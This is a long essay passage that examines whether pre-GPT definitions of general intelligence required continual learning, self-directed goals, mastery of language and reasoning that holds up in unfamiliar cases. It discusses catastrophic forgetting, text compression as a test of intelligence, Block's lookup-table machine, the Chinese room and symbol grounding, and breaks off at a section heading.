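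The network forgot because it stored everything in the same connections. An invented network with only two connections shows how. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where the *x*'s are the inputs and the *w*'s are the strengths of the connections. In problem A, both inputs are 1 and the answer should be 1. Training from zero raises both connections equally, to 0.5, and A is correct. In problem B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the answer should be 0. Training on B alone lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ at 0.5. B is now correct, but the output for A has fallen to 0.5. Both problems would be solved with *w*₁ at 0 and *w*₂ at 1. Training on a mixture of A and B would reach those values, but training on B alone would not reach them, because the error on A no longer enters the calculation.

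A designer could give every fact its own connections, but the network would then lose much of its value because, as French explains, shared connections also allow it to generalise from one case to another.

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought McCloskey and Cohen had made the problem look worse than it was. They repeated the experiment with two sets of 16 problems that didn't overlap. The average number of ones problems the network answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then let the network practise the ones again, mixed with new problems involving threes. Its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, and over the longer run it relearned them faster than it learned the threes. Some of the old knowledge had survived in the connections even though it no longer produced right answers. They blamed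 the forgetting on the strict separation of the two sets, since children go back to old sums while they learn new ones. According to French, later researchers found that not all forgetting was this shallow.

French also reports that when researchers first trained a network on a random sample from a very regular subject, later training in that subject no longer caused catastrophic forgetting, presumably because the new material resembled what the network had already learned. This might have made language models an exception, since few networks have had broader initial training. But recent experimental results suggest that this training doesn't protect them enough when they learn a new skill.

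### The same requirements in 2023

Voss later judged language models by almost the same standard as in his 2002 chapter. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) gives twelve requirements for AGI. A system must learn autonomously, incrementally and in real time, form new concepts, and adapt or unlearn what it knows. It must also cope with incomplete information and limited resources, much as in Wang's definition. The list puts more weight on language and abstract reasoning than the 2002 chapter did, but both texts include a short-term memory and a lasting store of knowledge.

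Voss and Jovanović thought it extremely unlikely that GPT models would grow into AGI with minor improvements, partly because the models were "pretrained", the "P" in the name. They took this to mean that a model had acquired almost none of its knowledge interactively or in real time. In a companion paper, *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), they noted that a language model's vectors, the lists of numbers with which it represents words and ideas, do not change while people use it. They still suggested using the models to help teach an AGI general knowledge.

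The same man had already demanded continued learning in 2002, for the same reason, which is evidence against the claim that critics invented the demand after language models had met the older standards. He had a commercial interest in it both times, because he was developing his own system meant to learn continuously.

Voss and Jovanović reported a test of that system, Aigo, against GPT-4 and Claude 2 in August 2023. Each system received 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones, and then 737 questions. For example, Tina is first described as wanting a dog and a cat, then as wanting only a cat. Aigo answered 88.89% of the questions correctly, Claude 2 35.33% and GPT-4 less than 1%. The company that makes Aigo designed the test and marked the answers, so the result needs independent confirmation. GPT-4 may also have failed because the test was too long for it. It could take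 in about 8,000 tokens at a time, and the whole test would have needed over 11,000 if each statement and question took ten. That doesn't explain Claude 2's score, because it had room for 100,000. The test measured how well the models used a long conversation, so a system that learned the facts permanently would have received the same marks as one that merely reread them.

### Can notes and retraining replace learning?

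Defenders of language models reply that the system as a whole learns, through the model's input, saved records and the developer's periodic retraining. On this view, Voss was wrong only about which part of the system would learn.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models can learn from their input. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters a description of some software tools and asked it to choose the right call for a user's request. The model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when the researchers added an expert's answer to its input. Its reasoning was also sound in the 50 cases they checked by hand. This is adaptation without retraining, but of an undemanding kind, because the expert had answered the same question. Shenfeld and colleagues started from the premise that today's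 systems "remain static after deployment".

Stored records are less dependable than the reply assumes. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. To answer them, a system may have to combine remarks from several chats, account for a user's change of plan, or state that the chats don't contain the answer. The accuracy of commercial assistants and models that accept long inputs fell by about 30% when they had to retain information across many chats. These were 2024 models, and newer products may do better, but in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues still scored GPT-5 at zero for long-term memory storage.

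That leaves retraining, where the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to reduce it by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question and writes its own response. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own responses, it changes less than it would by copying the expert. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's answers moved the model 1.26 nats (a unit for the difference between two sets of probabilities) from its original behaviour, while the teacher was 0.68 nats away.

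They then taught one model three skills, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once it began learning the next, so its broad initial training had not prevented forgetting. With the new method, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. This is probably the best evidence so far that catastrophic forgetting results from the training method and is avoidable in these networks, although three skills are far fewer than a person learns over a working life.

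*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) addresses the defender's argument directly, by comparing methods that change a model's parameters with methods that leave them alone. The researchers used the same model throughout, with 8 billion parameters, and tested eight methods. They measured forgetting as follows:

backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of [accuracy at the end − accuracy just after learning the task]

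If a model scores 80% when it has just learned a task and 50% at the end, that task contributes −30 points.

One experiment compared eight methods of teaching a model to use software tools, then answer questions about company finances, and then answer biology questions. One method, GEPA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the instructions in its input. It improved performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE, which keeps and edits a set of written notes, also improved and then declined during the same stage. Only a version of Shenfeld and colleagues' method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

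The written instructions failed somewhat as McCloskey and Cohen's network did when it learned sums. One piece of text had to serve every task, and revising it for biology damaged what it contained about finance. A company could avoid some of this by keeping a separate file for each kind of work and loading only the relevant one. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and the researchers also used a much smaller model than commercial ones.

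Another experiment tested whether a model could update facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without disturbing others. The methods ranked differently this time. Those like Shenfeld and colleagues', which keep a model close to its earlier behaviour, did poorly at replacing the outdated facts, a failure the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing". Such methods may protect old mistakes along with old skills. A form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for correct ones, adapted best, although it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

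Notes did better when the type of task stayed the same. In a series of tasks inside a web application, where each action affected what the model faced next, both ACE's notes and ordinary fine-tuning improved on the original model at every series length, though success declined as the series grew. The paralegal who has to remember how one judge wants exhibits numbered is in a similar position, and good notes may be enough for that sort of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* nevertheless concludes that methods based on the prompt alone are insufficient in most of the conditions tested.

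Language models can pick up rules and facts from their input, so Voss was wrong if he meant that a system trained in batches can do nothing new until someone retrains it. But he was right that they have trouble turning what they pick up into lasting ability. Even the successful experiments don't meet his requirement that learning be autonomous, because researchers chose the tasks, prepared the examples and decided when to update the model.

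### Does a general intelligence need its own goals?

A system can direct its own learning without choosing its own purpose. If an employer tells a trainee chef to master sauces, the employer has set the goal, but the trainee may still choose the recipes, notice that her hollandaise keeps splitting and practise until it doesn't. Voss required this kind of initiative, but he allowed the goals to be built in, set by someone else or generated by the system itself. Read strictly, his chapter doesn't require self-directed goals, so of the seven earlier lists, only the one by Adams and colleagues might.

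Definitions differed on self-directed action well before large language models. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2002 chapter required autonomous self-control, while neither Gubrud's definition nor Legg and Hutter's formula required a system to have goals of its own. In 2023, Voss and Jovanović described intelligent entities as agents that proactively initiate actions, and complained that work on narrow AI had neglected agency. Their description goes a little further than the 2002 chapter, although an agent can take the initiative in pursuing a goal its owner has set.

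In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report published in January 2019, during the transitional period, Eric Drexler denied that general capability required a unified agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could take on any task people wanted done, including unfamiliar ones, though no single system would have a general purpose or a plan for the world. Drexler also separated learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns fast and an expert intelligent because he performs well, but a machine need not do both. Developers could train a system in one place and supply the finished product in another.

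If Drexler was right, the first and fourth of the disputed limitations are properties of one component rather than limitations of general intelligence. A frozen model that acts only on request could still be part of a generally capable system. His account describes the business of selling language models fairly well, except that he emphasised many specialised services, while the companies have tended to use one broad model for many jobs.

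In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen had already argued against relying on systems that only answer questions. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to try and how long to think about a problem, so it should learn better than a system that waits for instructions. Branwen also argued that customers would prefer a machine that does the job to one that only gives advice. The argument supports Voss's view that a learner should select its own data. It favours letting an agent choose its means, but doesn't show that a useful agent must also choose its goals. Drexler could accept such agents as long as their tasks were bounded.

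Language models have become much better at choosing the means to complete a task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time people need, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

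To finish a task that would take a programmer two working days, a model has to divide it into parts, notice when an approach has failed and try another, with nobody prompting it at each step. So the complaint that language models act only when prompted is much weaker than it was in 2023, if it means that they can't sustain a course of action. But a 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take people, not how long the model works, and the model fails half the time at that length. METR also chooses the goal of every task and decides what counts as success. And the model starts each task with the same parameters, regardless of what it worked out during the last one.

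## Did they think that mastering language would be enough?

A system that learned as Voss wanted would acquire language along with everything else, but other researchers started from language. They thought a machine would need knowledge of the world, common sense and the ability to reason to fully understand ordinary text, so a machine with a complete command of language would be generally intelligent, or nearly so. Some critics replied that a machine might converse fluently without being intelligent. Others argued that words cannot mean anything to a machine that has no contact with the things they stand for.

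### Language as the problem that contains the others

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained why he had given up on high-quality machine translation. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," written about a boy who has just found his lost toy box. A human translator sees that this pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought that a program would need something like a universal encyclopedia to make such choices, an idea he considered too far-fetched to discuss.

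By the late 1980s researchers called problems of this kind "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with "NP-complete". NP-complete problems are a family of mathematical problems such that a fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for all. Erik Mueller wrote in his 1987 dissertation that solving any one AI-complete problem would solve all the others. Researchers usually counted understanding language as AI-complete, often along with translation and vision. Language is a natural candidate because anyone can pose a problem as a question in words.

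Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert other problems into it. The AI researchers had no such proofs, so when they called a task AI-complete, they were guessing that it couldn't be done without general intelligence. Language models now translate well, so people can conclude either that the models are generally intelligent or that translation didn't require general intelligence.

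### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same problem

A compression program saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, the ideal code for that word is −log₂ *p* bits long. A word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

Suppose a program is compressing the words on a Valentine's card, and its model makes the invented predictions in this table.

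| Word | Predicted probability | Cost | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| roses | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| are | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| red | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

The last column shows how arithmetic coding produces the code. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one segment for each possible next word, with lengths proportional to the words' probabilities. It keeps the segment for the actual word, divides that segment in the same way for the next word, and so on. The final interval is 1/16 wide. It contains exactly the numbers whose binary fractions begin 0.0110, so the four digits 0110 identify the message. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the words. At the usual 8 bits per character, the phrase would take 104 bits. With a worse model that gave "red" a probability of 1/1,024, the phrase would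 take 13 bits instead of 4.

The total length of the compressed text is the sum of the −log *p* terms, which is also the error that developers reduce when they train a language model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes current training methods as aiming for maximum compression.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that it always works if the compressor preserves alphabetical order, giving earlier texts earlier codes. Arithmetic coding does this, and its codes are at most two bits longer than the ideal. Without that condition, the equivalence probably fails. If one-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, which much of cryptography relies on), then for some data an efficient program can compress as well as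 theory allows while every efficient predictor does badly.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used prediction to estimate how far English can be compressed. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space needs 4.76 bits per character if all are equally likely. Accounting for how common each character is lowers the figure to 4.03, accounting for pairs lowers it to 3.32, and accounting for groups of three lowers it to about 3.1. Tables for longer groups were not available, so Shannon used people, who know a great deal about their language without being able to state it. A subject guessed a passage one character at a time, learning the right answer after each mistake, and in one passage guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly.

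Shannon pointed out that someone could replace every correctly guessed letter with a dash without losing any information. An identical twin who always made the same guesses could restore the text from the dashes and the remaining letters. The twin corresponds to the receiver's copy of the model.

In another experiment the subject could see the preceding 100 letters and kept guessing the next one until he was right. His first guess was correct in 80 of 100 samples. From such results Shannon calculated that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He couldn't be more exact because the guesses showed which letters a subject considered more likely, but not by how much.

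### Compression as a test of intelligence

Matt Mahoney, a student at the Florida Institute of Technology, turned this into a proposal for measuring AI in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). He observed that a person needs the same knowledge to answer "What are roses?" as to predict the next word after "Roses are". He argued that compressing text as well as possible is harder than winning Turing's imitation game, because a player can win with safe answers. Suppose 60% of people asked for the colour of a rose would say red. A machine that always said red would arouse no suspicion. But a compressor that gave "red" a probability of 99% would need 6.6 bits for any other answer and average about 2.7 bits per answer, while one with the correct probabilities would average 0.97.

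The best of the seven compression programs he tested needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, well above Shannon's range. He also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters, words or phrases, and found that the better compressors depended more on English grammar and meaning.

Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in 2009, explained how a perfect model of text would hold a conversation. To answer a question *q*, it would give each possible answer *a* the probability

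P(*a* | *q*) = P(*qa*) ÷ P(*q*)

where P(*qa*) is the probability of the question followed by that answer. If "What colour is grass?" made up 10 in a billion of all exchanges, and the same question followed by "Green" made up 8, the machine would say green 80% of the time. Language models answer questions in essentially this way, although further training changes the probabilities. The formula also means that a perfect predictor would repeat people's common mistakes as often as people make them.

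Like today's language models, the compressor in *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (Mahoney, 2000) used a neural network to predict text. Following earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil, it passed those predictions to an arithmetic coder. So the training objective of language models, the neural network and the method of answering questions had all been published well before GPT-3.

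He was more cautious about the result. He limited his claim to AI that works with text, which excluded vision and robotics, and considered it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. But he thought that anything a machine could be asked about in words could also be learned from words. A blind person, for example, can say what colour the sky is after being told. Nobody learns to swim by being told how, but swimming isn't a counterexample to his claim because a conversation can't test it.

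Others claimed more. In August 2006 Marcus Hutter, whose theory of ideal agents led to the formula for universal intelligence, began offering a prize for compressing the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia file. James Bowery (2006) publicised it in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, with an excerpt from Mahoney's rationale. The title leaves out half of Hutter's theory, in which an agent must act as well as predict. Legg and Hutter objected that the C-Test requires only prediction, and the same objection applies to compression. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, lists both compression and the pursuit of goals as the key ideas in a formal definition of intelligence.

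The contest soon showed the danger of treating a score as the threshold for intelligence. The best program's score fell from 1.466 bits per character in March 2006 to 1.319 in May 2007. In *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, Baldrson, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, took Shannon's upper figure of 1.3 as the threshold of human performance. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record fell to 1.278 in May 2009, but the program that set it was still only a file compressor. Shannon's figures came from a book's prose, stripped of punctuation and capitals, while about a quarter of the prize's billion-byte file consists of tables, links and formatting code, much of which is easy to predict. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) still questions whether a better score means more intelligence, and suspects that recent entries are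 overfitted to this one file.

### A correct method at the wrong scale

Hutter counts the size of the decompression program as part of the result. Without this rule, an entrant could store the whole text in the program and submit an empty file. The rule also excludes large language models, as Delétang and colleagues' results for one billion bytes of Wikipedia show.

| Compressor | Compressed size | With the program or model included |
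|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common file compressor | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, used in 7zip | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, 140 times as much as the text. If they are not counted, Chinchilla compresses the text to about 0.66 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. This figure may overstate the model's ability, because its training text included Wikipedia. Overlap with the training data is a less likely explanation for its results on images and audio. Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, but by learning in context from the data in its input, it compressed small grey photographs to less than half their original size, better than the image format PNG, and compressed recorded speech better than the audio format FLAC.

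*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the size rule is why the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset the extra terabyte.

Mahoney expected AI to need far less text than the trillions of tokens developers now train models on. He thought one gigabyte was roughly what a person reads, hears, writes and says in a lifetime, and warned that a much larger collection would lead to inferior models, since a program could then judge a sentence by counting how often it occurred. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a page about his doctoral work, he estimated that a solution to AI would require between 100 million and 10 billion characters. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, makes the related complaint that a truly intelligent system shouldn't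 need to take in the entire internet.

The compression programs also learn while they work, an ability that language models lost. Mahoney noted in 1999 that better compressors use earlier text to compress later text, and one compressed the whole Hardy novel to about 95% of the combined size of its two halves compressed separately. Hutter's contest favours programs that update themselves after each piece of text, because their entries don't have to include a large set of trained parameters. Language models are also built to predict text, but their training is separate from their use, so Mahoney's proposal supports critics who ask for learning from little data and for learning that continues.

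There is now some evidence linking compression to ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models and found that those that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. But these models share the same general design, so the correlation doesn't show that a good compressor of some other design would have those abilities.

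### Conversation without intelligence

The idea that conversation is evidence of a mind is much older than computers. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes accepted that someone could build a machine that spoke when touched, for example by crying out that it was hurt. But he denied that any machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest humans can, and he took only this open-ended conversation as a sign of reason.

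Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, replied by searching the user's sentence for keywords, matching it to a pattern and rearranging the words. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA matched the pattern "you … me" and replied "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, since a therapist can answer with questions and needn't appear to know anything. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA showed that people readily read understanding into a conversation, but not that such a simple program could fool a determined interrogator.

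In the preface to their 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without doing anything people would call thinking. It would look up each response in a dictionary that covered every possible situation and the history leading up to it. They suggested that a better definition would have to consider how a machine arrives at its answers, since working out a problem differs from remembering the solution.

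The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine works as follows:

1. The test lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed on a limited number of keys, so only a finite number of conversations are possible.
2. Programmers list every possible conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. The interrogator types a remark. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line.
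4. The interrogator responds. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.
5. This continues until the hour is over.

All of the machine's replies make sense, but Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster. He attributed the intelligence in the conversation to the programmers who made the list, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

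The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Shannon's work allows a rough estimate of its size. An hour of typing might come to 10,000 characters. At one bit per character, that makes about 2^10,000, or 10^3,010, plausible conversations. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. If the interrogator did half the typing, a list with only one reply to each thing they might type would still need about 10^1,505 entries.

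Block knew that his machine was impossibly large but didn't think this mattered. He argued that a definition of intelligence is wrong if a possible machine could meet it without being intelligent, even if nobody could build that machine. This argument applies to definitions of intelligence, but not to tests of real machines. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that if a machine has far too little storage for the list of replies Block's machine would need, passing a long enough conversation test is good evidence that it has some general ability to produce replies.

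A language model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each stores about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is too few for it to be Block's machine, so it must exploit regularities in language to produce most of its replies. Hutter's rule on program size would also exclude Block's machine because the machine is too large. However, neither argument rules out a system that relies on regularities much shallower than the knowledge a person would use.

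Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2011 to detect shortcuts of this sort. He disliked the imitation game because it rewards evasion and pretence, so he wanted short questions with definite answers. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small". A program that always chooses the first noun, or the one nearest the pronoun, therefore gets one version wrong. A person answers by thinking about how objects fit inside other objects.

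Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern (2012) explained in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* how a careless question could spoil the test. Suppose a program is told that some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, and is asked who "they" were. It can find the answer by checking whether "women" or "pills" usually goes with "pregnant". A good schema offers no such clue, but the people who write schemas can only exclude the clues they know about, and a model trained on trillions of words may find others. The schemas also test common sense only through words, so they leave open the objection of critics who thought words weren't enough.

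### Symbols without a world

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters. The man looks up their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. He doesn't know that the characters he receives are questions about a story and the ones he returns are answers. The rules are so good that readers outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program but still understands no Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

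According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not know what any of the words meant. Defenders of the systems reply respond that the memorised system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, just as a person's brain cells need not understand what the person understands. Searle's answer assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding inside him, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

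The "robot reply" puts the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man as more characters he couldn't understand, and that his answers might move the robot's arm without his knowing it. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself.

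Searle's Chinese room argument is about meaning and consciousness. He assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so no test score can refute him, and his argument doesn't imply that language models will fail at anything or that a machine is unable to do a job.

Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of words to the senses by training a neural network to sort camera images into categories such as "horse" and "stripes". The system could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it saw.

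Harnad thus identified the third disputed limitation, the lack of grounding, thirty years before GPT-3. He was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he saw neural networks as part of the remedy. But a network trained only on text has the same problem as the learner with the dictionary, because all its inputs are words.

The Hutter Prize's current FAQ answers this objection by arguing that a large enough body of text relates words to one another so thoroughly that a program could work out what they mean. It cites the deafblind writer Helen Keller as evidence, but she is a poor example of learning from text alone. She could touch, taste and smell, and she described grasping what "water" meant when her teacher spelled the word into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

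Hubert Dreyfus and Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence requires more than perception. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that people cope with everyday situations through bodily skills and a sense of what matters to them, and that nobody could write all of this down as facts and rules. He was mostly attacking programs made of explicit rules, which language models are not. But in the introduction to the 1992 edition, he argued that a neural network could generalise as people do only if it had human-like needs and a human-like body.

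Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built small robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move and perceive than to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning and language are fairly simple once an organism can act in the world. AI developers have since produced fluent language and advanced reasoning without first giving machines an insect's ability to move around. This is strong evidence against Brooks's view that builders must start with movement and perception, but perhaps weaker evidence against his view that these are the harder problem.

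Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (July 2020). The paper appeared two months after GPT-3 but discussed earlier models, so it belongs with the transitional texts. In their story, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but then the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

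Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. Their octopus thought experiment also implies that such a system could not give useful advice about fending off a bear with sticks, and that prediction has held up badly. Language models readily give such advice, because people have written so much about bears and sticks. A defender of the paper can still say that the advice makes sense only to the person who reads it, but that is a claim about meaning rather than behaviour.

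### A body, perception or a causal link

These writers require different things, and a model can have one of them without the others.

| Requirement | Who argued for it | Model trained only on text | Model that takes in images and operates software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body with its own needs and skills | Dreyfus, Brooks | Missing | Missing, unless it controls a robot, and even then it has no needs |
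| Perception that connects basic words to things | Harnad | Missing | Partly present |
| Some causal link between words and things | Supporters of the robot reply | Only through the people who wrote the text | Partly direct |

The last requirement is the easiest to meet. Someone who has never been to Peru can refer to it, because the word reached them through a chain of speakers that began with people who had been there. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a language model's words may refer to things in the same way, because its training text comes from people who used the words in contact with the world.

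Models trained on images and connected to tools have gone beyond text. If a model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the mistake, its words about the program have causes and effects outside the text. It has much better grounds for using the word "file" than the word "heavy". The old objection that computers deal only in words therefore no longer applies to many current systems, but the objection that they have no body still applies to most.

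Experiments suggest that the kind of input matters. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words on features such as how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it through sight or smell, and which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models agreed most closely with people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features. This is roughly what Harnad's argument would suggest, though a model that rates movement features poorly might still give good instructions for a physical task such as riding a bicycle.

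*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found more agreement. The researchers repeatedly gave models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they extracted 66 dimensions that the models seemed to use to compare objects. Most were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. Text evidently contains a lot of information about how people group objects. Neither experiment shows whether the models understand the words in Searle's sense, because both measure only answers.

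### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has revived the older idea in a new form. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026). Predicting the next word is a single task, like playing chess, but doing it well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Once a model has mastered it, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas regards generality and level of ability as separate, so he considers even the first large language models general, although they were barely articulate.

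Musser replies that language is a distinct faculty in humans. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

The human cases are weaker evidence against him than they seem. They show that a person can reason without language, but he claims that a system that masters language will also be able to reason. A better counterexample would be someone who speaks fluently but reasons badly. Some people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, come close, since they speak quite fluently despite an intellectual disability.

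The answer depends on what "mastering language" means. Speaking fluently and grammatically isn't enough, as ELIZA's successors and people with Williams syndrome show. Mahoney meant a much more demanding standard, predicting any text as well as possible. That includes predicting the last line of a new mathematical proof, which would require a system to be good at mathematics. Even a generally capable model would not prove that text prediction alone had been enough, because developers now also train their models on images and reward them for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

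## Did they require reasoning that holds up in unfamiliar cases?

All seven of the earlier lists require a general machine to cope with unfamiliar problems, but that requirement doesn't explain what would make a machine fail. Researchers who studied how particular AI systems failed published better explanations before the first GPT. Some blamed a lack of common sense. Others thought the systems couldn't recombine familiar parts, had no models of cause and effect, or needed far too many examples.

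### Common sense and brittleness

John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, gave a talk called "Programs with Common Sense" at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and published it the next year. For McCarthy, a program had common sense if it drew the fairly obvious conclusions from what it knew without further instructions. He proposed a program called the advice taker, which he and Minsky described in a progress report as a way to instruct a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones. A user could tell it a fact, such as where the car is, instead of writing a procedure, and the program would work out what followed. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk has to get to the airport. From facts about the desk, house and car, and rules about walking and driving, the program deduces that he should walk to his car and drive. Bar-Hillel, the sceptic about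 machine translation, told the symposium that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas.

McCarthy wrote in 1983 that expert systems, the programs built for a single field, were "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and "usually do not recognize their own limitations". In *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd quoted this complaint and tried to explain it. When people's specialised knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge, and then on analogies. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain it. Expert systems had nothing to fall back on. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper about the same project, gives the example of a program that has many rules about skin diseases but lacks the knowledge that inanimate objects don't get diseases, so nothing stops it from diagnosing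 a rusty car.

To make systems less brittle, Lenat and colleagues proposed Cyc, the hand-built database that Voss later criticised. They expected to spend a decade on it and to include facts that an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader knows them, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Language models have since learned a lot of such knowledge from text. In 2015 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis listed questions that people answer without any special training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Three years later, Marcus knew of nobody who had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Chatbots now answer them easily. Lenat and colleagues were therefore largely right that broad knowledge makes a system less brittle, but wrong that people would have to write it down for the machine. McCarthy's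 second complaint, that systems don't recognise their limitations, applies better to today's systems.

### Why someone who can think one thought can think another

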